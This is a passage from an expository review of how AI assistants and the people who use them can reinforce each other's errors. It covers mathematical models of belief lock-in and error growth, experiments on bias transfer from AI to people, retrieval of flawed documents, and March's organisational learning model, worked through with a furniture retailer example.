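The number of people may matter less than the formula implies. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to give each person's view less weight as a group gets bigger. If the AI divides a fixed amount of trust among its users, so that λ₁ = 1/(*N* − 1), the product is simply λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI's stated confidence more than their own. Nobody has measured λ₁ or λ₂ for a real chatbot, so it is unclear which version describes one better.

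The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI learns from sources other than its users. Its main result holds if trust changes slowly, as long as the product stays above one. But a person who catches the AI in an obvious mistake may suddenly stop trusting it.

### Simulated debates and real conversations

The paper also has a simulation in which the beliefs are sentences instead of numbers. One hundred agents, all simulated by the small model GPT-4.1 nano, discussed four topics from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority", simulated by the same model with access to the group's beliefs, before updating their own. Another model placed every belief on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions.

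On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. They began in two camps on whether US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier, and were almost unanimous after 200 rounds. Agents also converged in eight runs with different topics and starting beliefs.

The instructions probably explain part of this. The prompt told the agents that the authority had expertise, and that they must take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex. An agent that can't stay neutral has to move towards one end. The agents also received no new evidence between rounds, whereas in the mathematical model every agent makes a new observation each time. The simulation therefore shows that such a group can reach agreement through discussion alone, but not that the agreement would last if the agents received new evidence.

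Language models also may not change their minds the way people do. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 people in the UK who had read Reddit comments on three topics. None of the models reproduced the people's starting views. When the models had to make up those views themselves, they also failed to reproduce the people's changes of mind. Pohl and colleagues conclude that such simulations need realistic starting views to be reliable. The lock-in simulation took its starting beliefs from Reddit, so it avoids the worst of this problem.

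Qiu and colleagues studied real users with WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT's models through another website over about a year. They used a language model to extract concepts from users' messages and arranged 5.4 million of them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. They counted diversity as high if two randomly chosen concepts tended to be far apart on the tree. The main analysis covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

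If the loop exists, diversity should fall over time. For value-laden concepts, it fell among GPT-4 conversations but rose among GPT-3.5 conversations. For all concepts together, it fell for both models.

The second test was for sudden changes in the diversity trend. A new version of a model has usually learned from newer human data, so the trend should turn downwards when the website switches to it. The website switched versions three times, and on the main measure the trend turned downwards each time. Other measures gave less consistent results for the third switch.

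The researchers also followed individual heavy users, to check that the drops didn't just reflect different people joining the site. They ran this analysis in six ways, with between 181 and 272 users in those for which the paper gives a number. All six estimates pointed towards less diversity after an update, but only two were statistically significant. The estimate for the main measure fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07).

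This is early evidence, as Qiu and colleagues say. Three dates are very few, and a new version differs from the old one in much more than the age of its training data. It might be better at programming and so attract questions that are less likely to involve politics. The outcome is also not lock-in itself, since a person can ask about fewer subjects without changing any belief. The study did not measure whether users' beliefs were true or how firmly they held them.

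### When a person's own judgement is the echo

Laboratory experiments offer more control. Glickman and Sharot, whose face-judging experiment showed bias passing from people to a neural network and then to new people, ran a series of studies with 1,401 participants in all. Several of these studies help explain why an AI's echo is hard to recognise.

The researchers tested why the network exaggerated a slight human bias. When they trained it on correct answers with a three-point tilt towards "sad", it reproduced that tilt, but when they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it answered "sad" every time. If the data contain nothing else to learn, the best guess in every case is the more common answer. Inconsistent human judgements therefore make it easier for a network to turn a small bias into a large one.

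Participants were also more influenced by answers they believed came from an AI. They changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, but only 11% of the time when another person did. When the researchers swapped the labels, people changed their answer 32% of the time if they thought another person's judgements came from an AI, and 17% of the time if they thought the AI's came from a person. So the label accounted for most of the difference in immediate switching. Both the label and the AI's more consistent answers contributed to the bias that people learned gradually.

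In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right, each time before seeing an algorithm's answer. One algorithm overestimated by 25 points on average, and people who worked with it came to overestimate by 2.7 points, up from 0.6 at the start. Among 50 others who saw only this algorithm for five blocks of trials, the average overestimate was 5.0 points. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the measured influence was the same.

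Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator, had a similar effect. It produced White men 85% of the time when asked for pictures of a financial manager. Participants looked at six photographs and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing some of these pictures. They picked White men 32% of the time before and 38% after. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead went from 28% to 27%.

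These effects are mostly modest, and Glickman and Sharot don't know how long they last. But they weaken a common safeguard, in which a person forms a view before comparing it with the AI's. The participants did this, and their first answers still absorbed bias from the AI's earlier answers. If a reviewer's errors come to correlate with the AI's at 0.5, the two together are worth 1.3 independent sources instead of two, but to the reviewer the AI would just seem to be right most of the time.

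### A randomised test of the loop

WildChat records real users but has no control group. The laboratory experiments include controls, but they stop before the AI learns from the people it has influenced. A better test would randomly assign some people an AI that learns from them and others an AI that doesn't. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could run such trials with their own chatbots, and that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

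A simple version might use jars of coloured beads. Each week, participants would see ten beads from a jar, chat with an assistant about what share of the jar is red, and then give an estimate and say how sure they are. The researchers would know the right answer. They would randomly assign groups of 20 people to one of three assistants:

- The first bases its view on its own sample of beads and never sees the group's estimates.
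- The second receives the group's estimates every week and presents a summary of them as its own view.
- The third does the same, but also tells people how many different beads its view rests on and that their own are among them.

Halfway through, the researchers would swap the jar without telling anyone. If double counting causes lock-in, groups with the second assistant should become too confident and take longest to notice the swap. Results from the third assistant would show whether telling people about the echo is enough to prevent lock-in.

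The researchers would have to randomise whole groups, because people who share a learning assistant influence one another. This makes the trial expensive, because it needs more participants. With 1,200 people in 60 groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the effective-number formula gives 1,200/(1 + 19 × 0.2) = 250 independent people.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes a multiple-worlds experiment, in which separate copies of a population of AI agents face the same choices. A running record of recommendations could influence the agents, while the models and the options stayed the same. All the agents were language models, and the paper names mixed groups of people and AI as a next step.

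### Counting origins instead of documents

The most direct way to avoid double counting is to trace each document's claim to its origin, and then count the origins. A record of where a statement came from is called its *provenance*.

Suppose the retailer's drive holds nine reviews that all descend from the March summary, plus one customer's photograph of a misprinted label. Of the 45 possible pairs among these ten documents, 36 are pairs of copies with a correlation of 1, and the other nine have a correlation of 0. The average is 0.8, so the formula again gives about 1.2 sources, although there are two, the March guess and the photograph. The formula gives a lower number because it describes a plain average of all ten documents, in which the photograph gets only a tenth of the weight, while someone who counted origins would give it at least half.

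Tracing has to follow individual claims, because one document can contain both old and new information. The April summary drew on new complaints, which were evidence that sofas were still arriving late, but its claim about the courier came from March. An assistant with good provenance records could tell the manager in May that two months of complaints support the claim about late sofas, while a single guess supports the one about the courier.

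Statistics can't fully replace this. In Kohli's experiment, standard methods for weighting the nine models' votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even with access to the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify which models share errors. This helps when a panel answers thousands of similar questions, but the retailer has only one drive and one question about sofas.

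Researchers proposed ways to make claims traceable well before chatbots. *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology* describes a format that lets software read which work cites which and draw the citation network automatically. *Micropublications* proposes also linking each claim to the data and methods meant to support it. Greenberg and Puy's team had to reconstruct those links by reading the documents. Even then, 11% of the citation paths in the irrigation study ended in documents the researchers couldn't obtain.

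Even with a complete set of links, a person or a model has to open the source and check that it contains the claim. Between 30% and 40% of the irrigation paths ended in a document that didn't contain the figure, and software that only followed citations would have counted those paths as support.

Source labels can also be false, and models don't reliably require evidence that they're true. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that naming a source changed how much weight a model gave a message, even when nothing in the conversation showed that the message came from that source. A model could likewise give more weight to a forum post that begins "according to the manufacturer".

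Accurate labels may not help either if the reader hasn't learned how to use them. In Huang, Liu and colleagues' experiment, small models with ordinary training double-counted reports that were labeled as repeats. To prevent this, software would have to group reports by origin before the model receives them, or developers would have to train models to discount repeats.

Echoes of an AI answer are hardest to trace when they exist only in people's memories. When the manager asks in May what the courier's delays are costing, no file records that the word "courier" came from the assistant. A colleague's opinion would look like a second source, but it may come from talking with the manager or from months of reading the same summaries. The manager would get a more independent view from someone who packs the sofas and has never used the assistant.

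## What makes errors grow or fade across a population

An assistant's answers can reach people who never use it, such as a sofa packer who hears at lunch that the courier is to blame. The assistant can also learn from documents those people write. Three recent mathematical models describe when errors grow or fade in such a population. The outcome in these models depends on how quickly the AI updates, how much people check, and how much new information AI-made data contain, whereas in the model by Qiu and colleagues it depended on a threshold of trust between people and the AI.

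### An AI that averages everyone's beliefs

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, start from the DeGroot model, in which people keep replacing their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs around them. Each person makes one observation at the start, which is correct on average, and nobody observes anything new after that. The researchers then add an AI that averages people's beliefs and reports the result back to them:

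*x*ᵢ′ = (1 − *β*ᵢ) Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ + *β*ᵢ*y*

*y*′ = *ρy* + (1 − *ρ*) Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ

A prime marks the next round, and the symbols mean the following:

- *x*ᵢ is person *i*'s belief, for instance about what share of late sofas are the courier's fault.
- *s*ᵢⱼ is the share of attention that person *i* pays to person *j*.
- *β*ᵢ is how far person *i* relies on the AI, from 0 to 1.
- *y* is the AI's answer.
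- *w*ⱼ is person *j*'s weight in the AI's training data. These weights add up to 1.
- *ρ* is how much of its old answer the AI keeps each round. An AI with *ρ* near 1 updates slowly, and one with *ρ* near 0 updates fast.

Everyone eventually reaches the same belief. The *learning gap* is the distance between that consensus and the simple average of all the original observations, which is the best estimate the group could have made. The AI helps if the gap is smaller than it would have been without it.

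There is usually a gap even without AI, because well-connected people have too much influence. Suppose the retailer has 200 shop staff and 100 warehouse staff, and each person has one equally good observation. Shop staff should supply 67% of the consensus. They supply 76% if two people in the same group are five times as likely to talk as two people in different groups, and 79% if they are 41 times as likely.

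The next case adds an AI whose training data represent the two groups in proportion to their size. The table applies the model's formula to four situations. In each, one group gives the AI a weight of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. The slow AI has *ρ* = 0.9 and the fast one has *ρ* = 0.1.

| Contact within groups | Who relies on the AI | Shop staff's share, no AI | With slow AI | With fast AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
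| 5 times as likely | Mostly warehouse | 76% | 71% | 78% |
| 5 times as likely | Mostly shops | 76% | 66% | 63% |
| 41 times as likely | Mostly warehouse | 79% | 77% | 89% |
| 41 times as likely | Mostly shops | 79% | 58% | 39% |

The slow AI brings the consensus closer to 67% in all four situations, while the fast one moves it further away in three. No single choice of training weights makes the fast AI help in every situation, because it helps in the second row only if shop staff make up at least 59% of the training data, and in the third row only if they make up less than 47%.

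Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Because a developer rarely knows how divided a population is or who relies on the AI, they look for training weights that shrink the gap at every level of division within a given range and for every pattern of reliance. Some range of weights does this if the AI updates more slowly than a certain threshold, but none does if it updates faster. The proof covers strongly divided populations. When the majority is twice the size of the minority, the range of division has to extend beyond 40 times as much contact within groups as between them.

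The AI's first answer averages people's original observations, made before they had influenced one another. An AI that updates very slowly keeps giving that answer until everyone has adopted it. One that updates quickly soon replaces it with averages of newer opinions, which the AI's answers and other people's views have already shaped. The group that relies less on the AI then has more influence, because it keeps its own view while the other group follows the AI. The right training weights therefore depend on who uses the AI.

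The model makes slow updating look better than it would be in practice, because the truth in the model never changes and the first poll never goes out of date. If the retailer switched couriers in June, a slow assistant would keep reporting what people thought in March.

Giving extra weight to the minority in the training data isn't a reliable fix either. When both groups rely on the AI equally and lightly, it helps at moderate levels of division but overcorrects in a well-mixed population. In a very divided population, the groups have too little contact to keep the AI's answer in check. Favouring the majority too strongly always does harm, and for a majority twice the size of the minority, the threshold is 80% of the training weight.

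### Several local AIs instead of one

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global AI with two local ones, in a setting where each group has first-hand knowledge of only one of two topics. At the retailer, warehouse staff might know about labels and shop staff about what customers say. Each local AI trains only on the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does.

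The local AIs improve the consensus on both topics. Suppose contact is five times as likely within groups, *ρ* is 0.5, and people give a weight of 0.5 to their own group's AI and 0.25 to the other. The consensus then loses 7% of what shop staff know about their topic and 26% of what warehouse staff know about theirs, compared with 24% and 76% without any AI.

A single global AI can't match this because it uses the same training weights for both topics, so shop staff supply the same share of both consensuses. If that share is 70%, the group loses 30% of what shop staff know about customers and 70% of what warehouse staff know about labels. The two losses always add up to 100%, so improving one topic makes the other worse. They also add up to 100% without any AI. Local AIs reduce both losses, so theirs add up to less than 100%, and a global AI must do worse on at least one topic.

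The proof assumes that people who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of zero instead of no belief, which lowers the average. It also assumes that the global AI weights people in the same proportions on every topic. A real language model might learn to give warehouse staff more weight on labels, and in this model it would then count as two local AIs. The result supports training on people with first-hand knowledge more than it supports having many small models.

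### Errors that people amplify

Averaging can't make an error larger than the largest error anyone started with. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, allow errors to grow as people repeat and reshare them. Their model begins with a network of people, but its long-run behaviour depends on two numbers, the average error in society, *e*, and the AI's error, *q*. Both measure how far a set of beliefs is from the truth, with zero meaning no error. Without any filtering, the equations are

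*e*′ = (1 − *δ*)[(1 − *μ*)*αe* + *μq*]

*q*′ = *γq* + (1 − *γ*)*e*

where

- *δ* is the share of error that people remove each round by checking or forgetting;
- *μ* is the share of people's information that comes from AI;
- *α* is how much errors grow when people pass them on to one another, with 1 meaning no change;
- *γ* is how much of its old error the AI keeps when its developer retrains it.

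To find out whether errors grow, suppose both errors are equal to 1. In the next round, the AI's error is *γ* + (1 − *γ*), which is still 1. The error in society is

(1 − *δ*)[(1 − *μ*)*α* + *μ*].

If this expression is below one, society's error has fallen, which lowers the AI's error in the following round. Smaller errors in one round always lead to smaller errors in the next, so both keep shrinking towards zero. If the expression is above one, both keep growing. Bos and Bosi derive the same condition using matrix algebra.

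Suppose *α* is 1.3 and *μ* is 0.4. The bracketed term is then 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.4 = 1.18. If people remove 10% of error each round, the result is 0.9 × 1.18 = 1.06 and errors grow, while removing 20% gives 0.8 × 1.18 = 0.94 and errors fade. Errors stay level when people remove about 15% each round.

When the result is 1.06, errors grow by less than 6% a round because the AI's error takes time to follow society's. With a retraining weight of *γ* = 0.5, they eventually grow by 3.7% a round and double in about 19 rounds. With *γ* = 0.9, they grow by 1.5% a round and double in about 47. The condition doesn't include *γ*, so slower retraining reduces the growth rate but can't prevent growth.

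### What AI use and filtering do in this model

The part in square brackets is a weighted average of *α* and 1, and AI use moves it towards 1. If errors would fade without AI, they also fade with it, however much AI people use. In the example, errors would grow without AI at either rate of checking, since 0.9 × 1.3 is 1.17 and 0.8 × 1.3 is 1.04, both above 1. When people remove 20% of error, getting 40% of their information from AI makes errors fade.

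This happens because the AI in these equations adds no new error. It passes on a mixture of its old error and society's, without exaggerating it as people do.

*Upstream filtering* removes a share *κ* of the AI's error before anyone sees it. This could mean testing a model's accuracy before release or adding a fact-checking step to its answers. The condition for errors to fade becomes

(1 − *δ*)[(1 − *μ*)*α* + *μ*(1 − *κ*)] < 1.

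The table shows how much filtering this requires when *α* is 1.3 and people remove 10% of error each round.

| Share of information from AI | Share of AI error to filter out |
|---|---|
| 10% | Even 100% isn't enough |
| 20% | 64% |
| 40% | 17% |
| 60% | 1% |
| 80% | None |

Where filtering AI answers is necessary and can work, the amount required falls as AI use rises. This is because when people get little of their information from AI, filtering it does little to reduce the errors they pass to one another. Bos and Bosi conclude instead that heavier AI use calls for stronger filtering. In their formula, the required filtering does rise with AI use if errors would fade without AI, but in that case no filtering is necessary.

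Filtering has a clearer benefit if the AI keeps making the same mistakes regardless of what society believes. In that version of the model, errors never fade completely. With *α* = 1.3, *μ* = 0.4 and *δ* = 0.2, society's error settles at about 85% of the AI's. Filtering out half of the AI's error would halve the error that society settles at.

AI use could also make errors grow by discouraging people from checking. In an extension of the model, people choose how much to check and do less of it when AI content is more common or less accurate. If heavier AI use lowered *δ* from 0.2 to 0.1, the 0.94 in the example would rise to 1.06. This danger seems more plausible than the basic loop, but the extension assumes that people respond this way and includes no data on how strongly.

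When people mostly talk to others like themselves, errors survive longer in each group, although the condition under which they grow stays the same. When a few people or platforms have most of the influence, filtering what reaches them reduces errors more than spreading the same effort evenly across the population.

In this model, errors can grow only if *α* is above 1, and the argument that it is above 1 is thin. To justify their equations, Bos and Bosi start from people who average one another's beliefs, which would make *α* at most 1. They then add amplification to represent resharing and ranking algorithms. A false story could plausibly become more extreme as people retell it, but the size of *α* is a guess.

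### When AI data replace human data

*Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) models firms that choose either people or AI to make decisions, which then become data for later AI. Every firm tries to hit a moving target, such as what customers will want this year. A person relies mainly on a new observation of the target, while an AI combines its own new observation with an archive of every firm's past decisions. The archive usually makes the AI's decision more accurate, but less informative to anyone who later studies it, because much of the decision repeats what was already in the archive.

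Data quality, *K*, is how precisely the archive locates the target (one divided by the variance of the best estimate). In the version that the paper fits to generative AI, it changes as follows:

1/*K*′ = *φ*²/(*K* + *d*[*f* + (1 − *f*)(*u*/(*u* + *K*))²]) + *v*

Here *f* is the share of firms that use people, *d* is how much information a round of decisions would add if every firm did, and *u* is the precision of the AI's own observation. The target's position carries over to the next round with strength *φ*, and its random movements have variance *v*.

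The long denominator represents the information that the latest decisions add to the archive. The rest of the formula represents the quality the archive loses because the target moves and old data go out of date.

The AI gives its own observation a weight of *u*/(*u* + *K*), where *u* is the precision of that observation and *K* is the quality of the archived data. The information an AI decision adds depends on the square of that weight. The paper sets *u* at 8, which is 8% of the precision of a person's observation. If every firm used people, *K* would settle at about 94. The AI's weight would then be 8/102, or 0.078, and its square would be 0.006, so an AI decision would add about 0.6% as much new information as a human one. A better archive lowers this figure further because the AI relies on it more.

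A better archive also makes AI more attractive to firms, so *f* falls. What happens next depends on whose data are better.

If AI data are much better than human data, adoption reinforces itself, because each firm that uses AI improves the archive and makes AI worth using for more firms. The model can then have several *steady states*, levels of data quality that persist once reached. For example, hardly any firms might use AI when the archive is poor, while nearly all do when it is good. The paper illustrates this with the board game Go, where programs can learn by playing against themselves. It assumes the AI's observations are 100 times as precise as a person's, and a 5% cut in the cost of AI then moves adoption from zero to 100%.

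If the two kinds of data are about equally good, adoption has little effect on the archive, and there is one stable steady state.

If AI data are much worse than human data, data quality can cycle. When the archive is good, firms switch to AI, but their decisions then add little information and the archive deteriorates. Firms then return to human labour, which restores the archive and makes AI attractive again. The paper shows such cycles in a simulation where the AI's observations are a tenth as precise as a person's.

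The paper's theorem about this case shows only that, near the steady state, higher quality in one round can lead to lower quality in the next, which is a weaker result than the simulation suggests. If data quality starts one point above its steady state, and each round reverses the gap and halves it, quality will be half a point too low after one round and a quarter of a point too high after two, and the cycle will soon die out. Lasting cycles require each swing to be larger than the one before, at least near the steady state. That can happen if firms have such similar labour costs that many of them switch at once. Elsewhere the paper treats one round as about ten years, so a full cycle would take about twenty.

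### A figure from image generators

For today's generative AI, the paper predicts an overshoot instead of lasting cycles. After a sudden fall in the cost of AI, adoption jumps to nearly 100% and then settles at 70–75% as the archive gets worse. According to the formula, that much AI use lowers data quality by roughly 40% in the long run.

This prediction depends on the 8% figure, which comes from a 2023 experiment that repeatedly trained an image generator on its own pictures. A standard measure of how much its pictures differed from real ones rose by about 300%. Two other studies found rises of over 400% and over 700%, so the paper used the mildest result. But the experiment and the model describe different kinds of decline. The image generator got worse because each generation copied the last one's errors, while the real pictures it was supposed to resemble stayed the same. In the model,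 the archive gets worse because the target moves and too few new observations come in.

The fitted version also leaves out public information, such as published market figures. Without it, a person's decision reflects only their own observation, while the AI's decision always partly repeats the archive. This setup makes human data better, however good the AI's observations are. The paper reports that its results hold when the model is refitted with some public information included. It also notes that reasoning models may contribute more new information than the systems behind the 8% figure, which would make the fall in data quality smaller.

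The economic problem doesn't depend on the exact number. A firm that uses AI gets the benefit, while everyone who later relies on the archive shares the cost. If AI data are worse, firms in a competitive market will use too much AI, and the paper recommends a tax. A monopoly seller would already keep prices high and adoption low, so in that case the paper recommends a subsidy. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) describes the same kind of dilemma, in which using AI benefits each person now but makes later models worse. *Generative AI Meets Data Quality* (Chang, Xie and Zhang, 2025) models a similar trade-off, in which AI data are cheap but lead to more errors in production. In *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026), shared data quality and workers' skills together produce several steady states.

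### Agreement, measurement and the limits of growth

The three main models give different advice on some practical questions:

| | Acemoglu and colleagues | Bos and Bosi | *Generative AI and Data Quality* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh evidence after the start | None | People remove some error each round | New observations every round |
| More AI use | Helps or harms, depending on who uses it | Reduces amplification, unless people check less | Lowers data quality if AI data are worse |
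| Slower retraining | Helps | Delays growth but doesn't prevent it | Not modelled |
| Bad outcome | Consensus that ignores some of the evidence | Errors that keep growing | Poor data, or cycles |

In all of the models, a loop does less harm when more of its information comes from outside it. That information might be observations the AI has not yet influenced, corrections people make after checking, or decisions based on something new. None of the models predicts that AI use always makes knowledge worse.

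The models differ most on how often to retrain. A developer who followed Acemoglu and colleagues would retrain less often, but in the data-quality model old data lose value as the world changes. A reasonable compromise would be to update quickly on fresh evidence and slowly on what people say they believe. None of the models includes an AI that can tell fresh evidence from stated beliefs, so they don't test this compromise.

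Hardly any of the parameters have been measured. Surveys measure how often people use chatbots, but not the share of their beliefs that comes from chatbots, which *β* and *μ* represent. Developers know which websites they train on, but not how much weight each social group ends up with. The data-quality model takes its figures for the moving target from data on economic output and its figure for AI from images.

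The checking rate *δ* would be easier to estimate, at least inside one organisation. The retailer could take a sample of mistakes in its files and count how many were corrected within a month. A sample of about 200 would give the rate to within five percentage points. That might still not be precise enough, since in the example with *α* = 1.3 and *μ* = 0.4, errors switch between fading and growing at a checking rate of about 15%.

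Even with perfect measurements, Bos and Bosi's model couldn't predict how a growing error ends, because the model is *linear*: doubling the errors in one round doubles them in the next. Once the growth rate settles, errors therefore grow by the same percentage every round, however large they already are. At 1.5% a round, an error would be 1,000 times its original size after about 460 rounds. But if people think the courier causes 1% more of the late sofas than it does, that error can't grow 1,000-fold, because nobody can blame the courier for more than 100% of them. The equations are also approximations that hold only when beliefs are close to the truth, so they stop applying well before the error reaches that limit.

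A result above one therefore means that a small error will grow. As with a loop gain above one, something eventually limits the growth, but the condition doesn't determine at what level. The same initial growth rate could end with 5% of people believing the mistake, or 95%.

The model by Acemoglu and colleagues is also linear, but its beliefs can't grow without limit, because an average always lies between the lowest and highest beliefs that go into it. To show where a growing error stops, a model needs rates that change as the error grows. The data-quality model includes this kind of change for data, since firms return to human labour when AI gets worse. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar include it for human effort, and find that shared knowledge can eventually disappear if good AI advice leaves people with too little reason to learn.

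## How stored answers accumulate in an organisation

A single organisation is much smaller than the populations in these models, and it keeps much of its knowledge in files. A few adopted answers can therefore make up most of what an assistant finds on a subject.

Suppose the retailer's shared drive holds 100,000 files, but only five of them, all written by people, discuss why deliveries are late. If the manager files one AI summary a month and nobody else writes about the subject, AI will have written 12 of the 17 relevant files (71%) after a year. Those 12 files will make up only about 0.01% of the drive, so measuring the AI-written share of the whole drive would not reveal the problem. On the open web, twelve new pages on a popular subject would be among thousands of others.

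An assistant also has less to check a company document against. When it reads a false claim about a famous battle, it may have learned the truth in training, but its training included nothing about the retailer's parcels.

*RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) tested how much models depend on the documents they retrieve. Five models answered multiple-choice exam questions using short reference articles, some of which contained deliberate errors. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, got 42.3% of the questions right without any articles and 98.6% with correct ones. With articles that supported a plausible wrong answer, it got 27%, hardly better than guessing among four options. This was a harsh test because the search returned only articles with that type of error. A real drive usually holds a mixture, but on a narrow question like the cause of the late sofas, most files could share one mistake.

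### Approval and turnover

Approval can turn a guess into an official record. Say the head of operations approves the March review, and the manager moves it to a folder called "Approved reports". If the retailer has set its assistant to prefer approved files, the assistant now uses the review in more answers, which raises *n*. Readers probably trust the review more too, which raises *a*.

How much readers should trust the approved reviews in the folder depends on how many drafts the head of operations checked before signing, and they can't tell that from the folder. Suppose 30% of draft reviews are wrong, and a proper check catches 90% of those. If the head of operations checks every draft, about 4% of approved reviews are wrong. If they check one in five and sign the rest unread, about 26% are wrong.

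Staff turnover removes the people who know how a document was produced. Suppose only the manager and a warehouse supervisor remember that nobody checked the March review. If a quarter of the staff leave each year, the chance that both have gone is 33% after three years and 58% after five. Their successors can read the review, but they have nobody to ask whether it was checked.

AI might also make up for absent staff. Brekke and Yu (2026), in *Why your company keeps forgetting what it knows*, give the example of a specialist who takes a year of parental leave. They argue that generative AI can serve as an "operational memory layer" that connects stored knowledge to current decisions. That would help a great deal if the specialist's files are sound. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a survey of research on AI and human knowledge, argues that pooling written knowledge can build up or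 deplete what an organisation knows, depending partly on whether people can still verify that knowledge after staff or systems change. Nobody could verify the March review from its text alone, because it doesn't mention that the manager never phoned the warehouse.

### James March's model of mutual learning

The best-known model of how an organisation and its members learn from each other comes from James March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. It has three parts:

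- *Reality* is a list of 30 yes-or-no questions, each with a right answer. At the retailer, one might be "Does the warehouse print the right postcodes?"
- The 50 *individuals* each believe yes, believe no or have no view on each question. Their starting beliefs are random.
- The *code* is the organisation's official set of beliefs, which it stores in its procedures, norms and rules. The code starts with no view on anything.

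Each round, beliefs change in two ways:

1. Individuals learn from the code. If the code has a view that differs from a person's, that person adopts it with probability *p*₁.
2. The code learns from the individuals who are right about more questions than it is. On each question, it tends to move towards their majority view. If *k* more of them disagree with the code than agree with it, the code stays unchanged with probability (1 − *p*₂)ᵏ.

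For example, suppose *p*₂ is 0.5, and seven of the better-informed people disagree with the code while four agree. Then *k* is 3, and the code has a 12.5% chance of staying as it is.

Nobody in the model observes reality directly. Knowledge improves only because beliefs from better-informed people enter the code and everyone else copies the code. Eventually all 50 people hold the beliefs in the code, right or wrong, and learning stops.

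James March simulated each setting 80 times. The organisation ended up with by far the most knowledge when the code learned quickly and the individuals learned slowly. When individuals learned quickly, it was better for the code to learn slowly.

The code can learn only from people who disagree with it, and fast learners soon stop disagreeing. Fast learning still seems sensible to each individual, because the code is closer to the truth than the average person is. Suppose the code has adopted a wrong belief about the postcodes. About 17 of the 50 people started with the right one. If *p*₁ is 0.9 and the code doesn't change, on average 1.7 of them still hold it after one round and 0.2 after two. If *p*₁ is 0.1, about six still hold it after ten rounds, which gives the code far more time to learn from them.

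A mixture of fast and slow learners produced more knowledge than a uniform group with the same average speed. The slow learners contributed more than their share of the improvement, but the fast learners gained more of the knowledge. So nobody has an obvious reason to learn slowly, just as the manager has little reason to spend an afternoon on the phone to help colleagues.

*Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning* (2024) simplified the model enough to solve its simplest cases mathematically. The solutions agreed well with simulations.

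### Newcomers and a changing world

James March also let people leave and reality change. Each round, every person leaves with probability *p*₃, and a newcomer with random beliefs takes their place. The right answer to each question flips with probability *p*₄.

When individuals learned quickly, moderate turnover improved the code. Newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they were sometimes right where the code was wrong. When individuals learned slowly, there was already plenty of disagreement, and turnover made the code worse.

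Turnover mattered most when reality kept changing. When each correct answer had a 2% chance of flipping per round, the code improved at first and then declined until it was no better than random guessing. Everyone had come to agree, so nobody noticed the changes. Replacing 10% of people each round prevented this decline and kept the code at a moderate level of knowledge.

So turnover can do good as well as harm, depending on what newcomers bring. A recruit from another furniture company may know that labelling software often prints wrong postcodes, and could correct the retailer's view, but won't know what happened at the retailer in March. Newcomers mostly have no view about the organisation's own past, so they can't bring the variety on that subject that turnover supplies in the model. James March adds that turnover helps less if an organisation recruits people who already think as it does.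 It could also help less if new employees put all their questions to the assistant in their first week.

### An assistant in the role of the code

An assistant that searches the shared drive works much like James March's code, and it speeds up learning in both directions. Staff can get the retailer's accepted view in seconds, which probably raises *p*₁. The drive indexes new files overnight, which raises *p*₂. In the model, an organisation whose members learn quickly does better if its code learns more slowly, so the retailer may benefit from waiting before it adds new summaries to the index. Slow updating also did better in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, for the related reason that it keeps people's independent observations from being drowned out.

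The comparison is inexact because James March's code is updated only from people whose beliefs are more accurate than the code, and a real organisation can't easily identify those people. The retailer's drive has no such filter, so a summary by someone who guessed can rank above a note by someone who counted parcels. But real staff can check facts directly, for example by looking at a label in the warehouse, which people in the model can't do.

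Later simulations that add machine learning to models of this kind suggest that relying on what the machines learn can help an organisation in a changing environment, but only if it invests heavily in setting up the systems and coordinating them with people. In a theoretical paper, *Fading Memories*, Gerlach and Lange (2026) argue that traditional rule-based software preserves an organisation's knowledge, while machine learning systems can help erode it because their predictions depend on historical data.

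An organisation may be able to preserve some variety by rewarding originality. *When AI performs, what remains?* describes an experiment in which such rewards led writers to copy fewer AI suggestions word for word. Their texts were more varied than those of other AI users, though less varied than texts written without AI.

### Saving answers automatically

At the retailer, a person decides what to save. *Bidirectional RAG* (Chinthala, 2025) tested software that automates this decision. The experiment used 500 questions from each of four datasets, three covering general knowledge and one containing programming questions from Stack Overflow. It compared a system that saved nothing, one that saved every answer, and one that saved only answers that passed three checks.

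| | Save nothing | Save everything | Save checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 20.3% | 70.5% | 40.6% |
| Documents added | 0 | 500 | 140 |
| Citation quality (0–100) | 58.3 | 16.8 | 33.0 |
| Seconds per question | 32 | 54 | 71 |

*Coverage* is the share of questions for which the search finds a document whose embedding is close enough to the question's. Citation quality is an F1 score, which is high only if an answer cites most of the right sources and few wrong ones.

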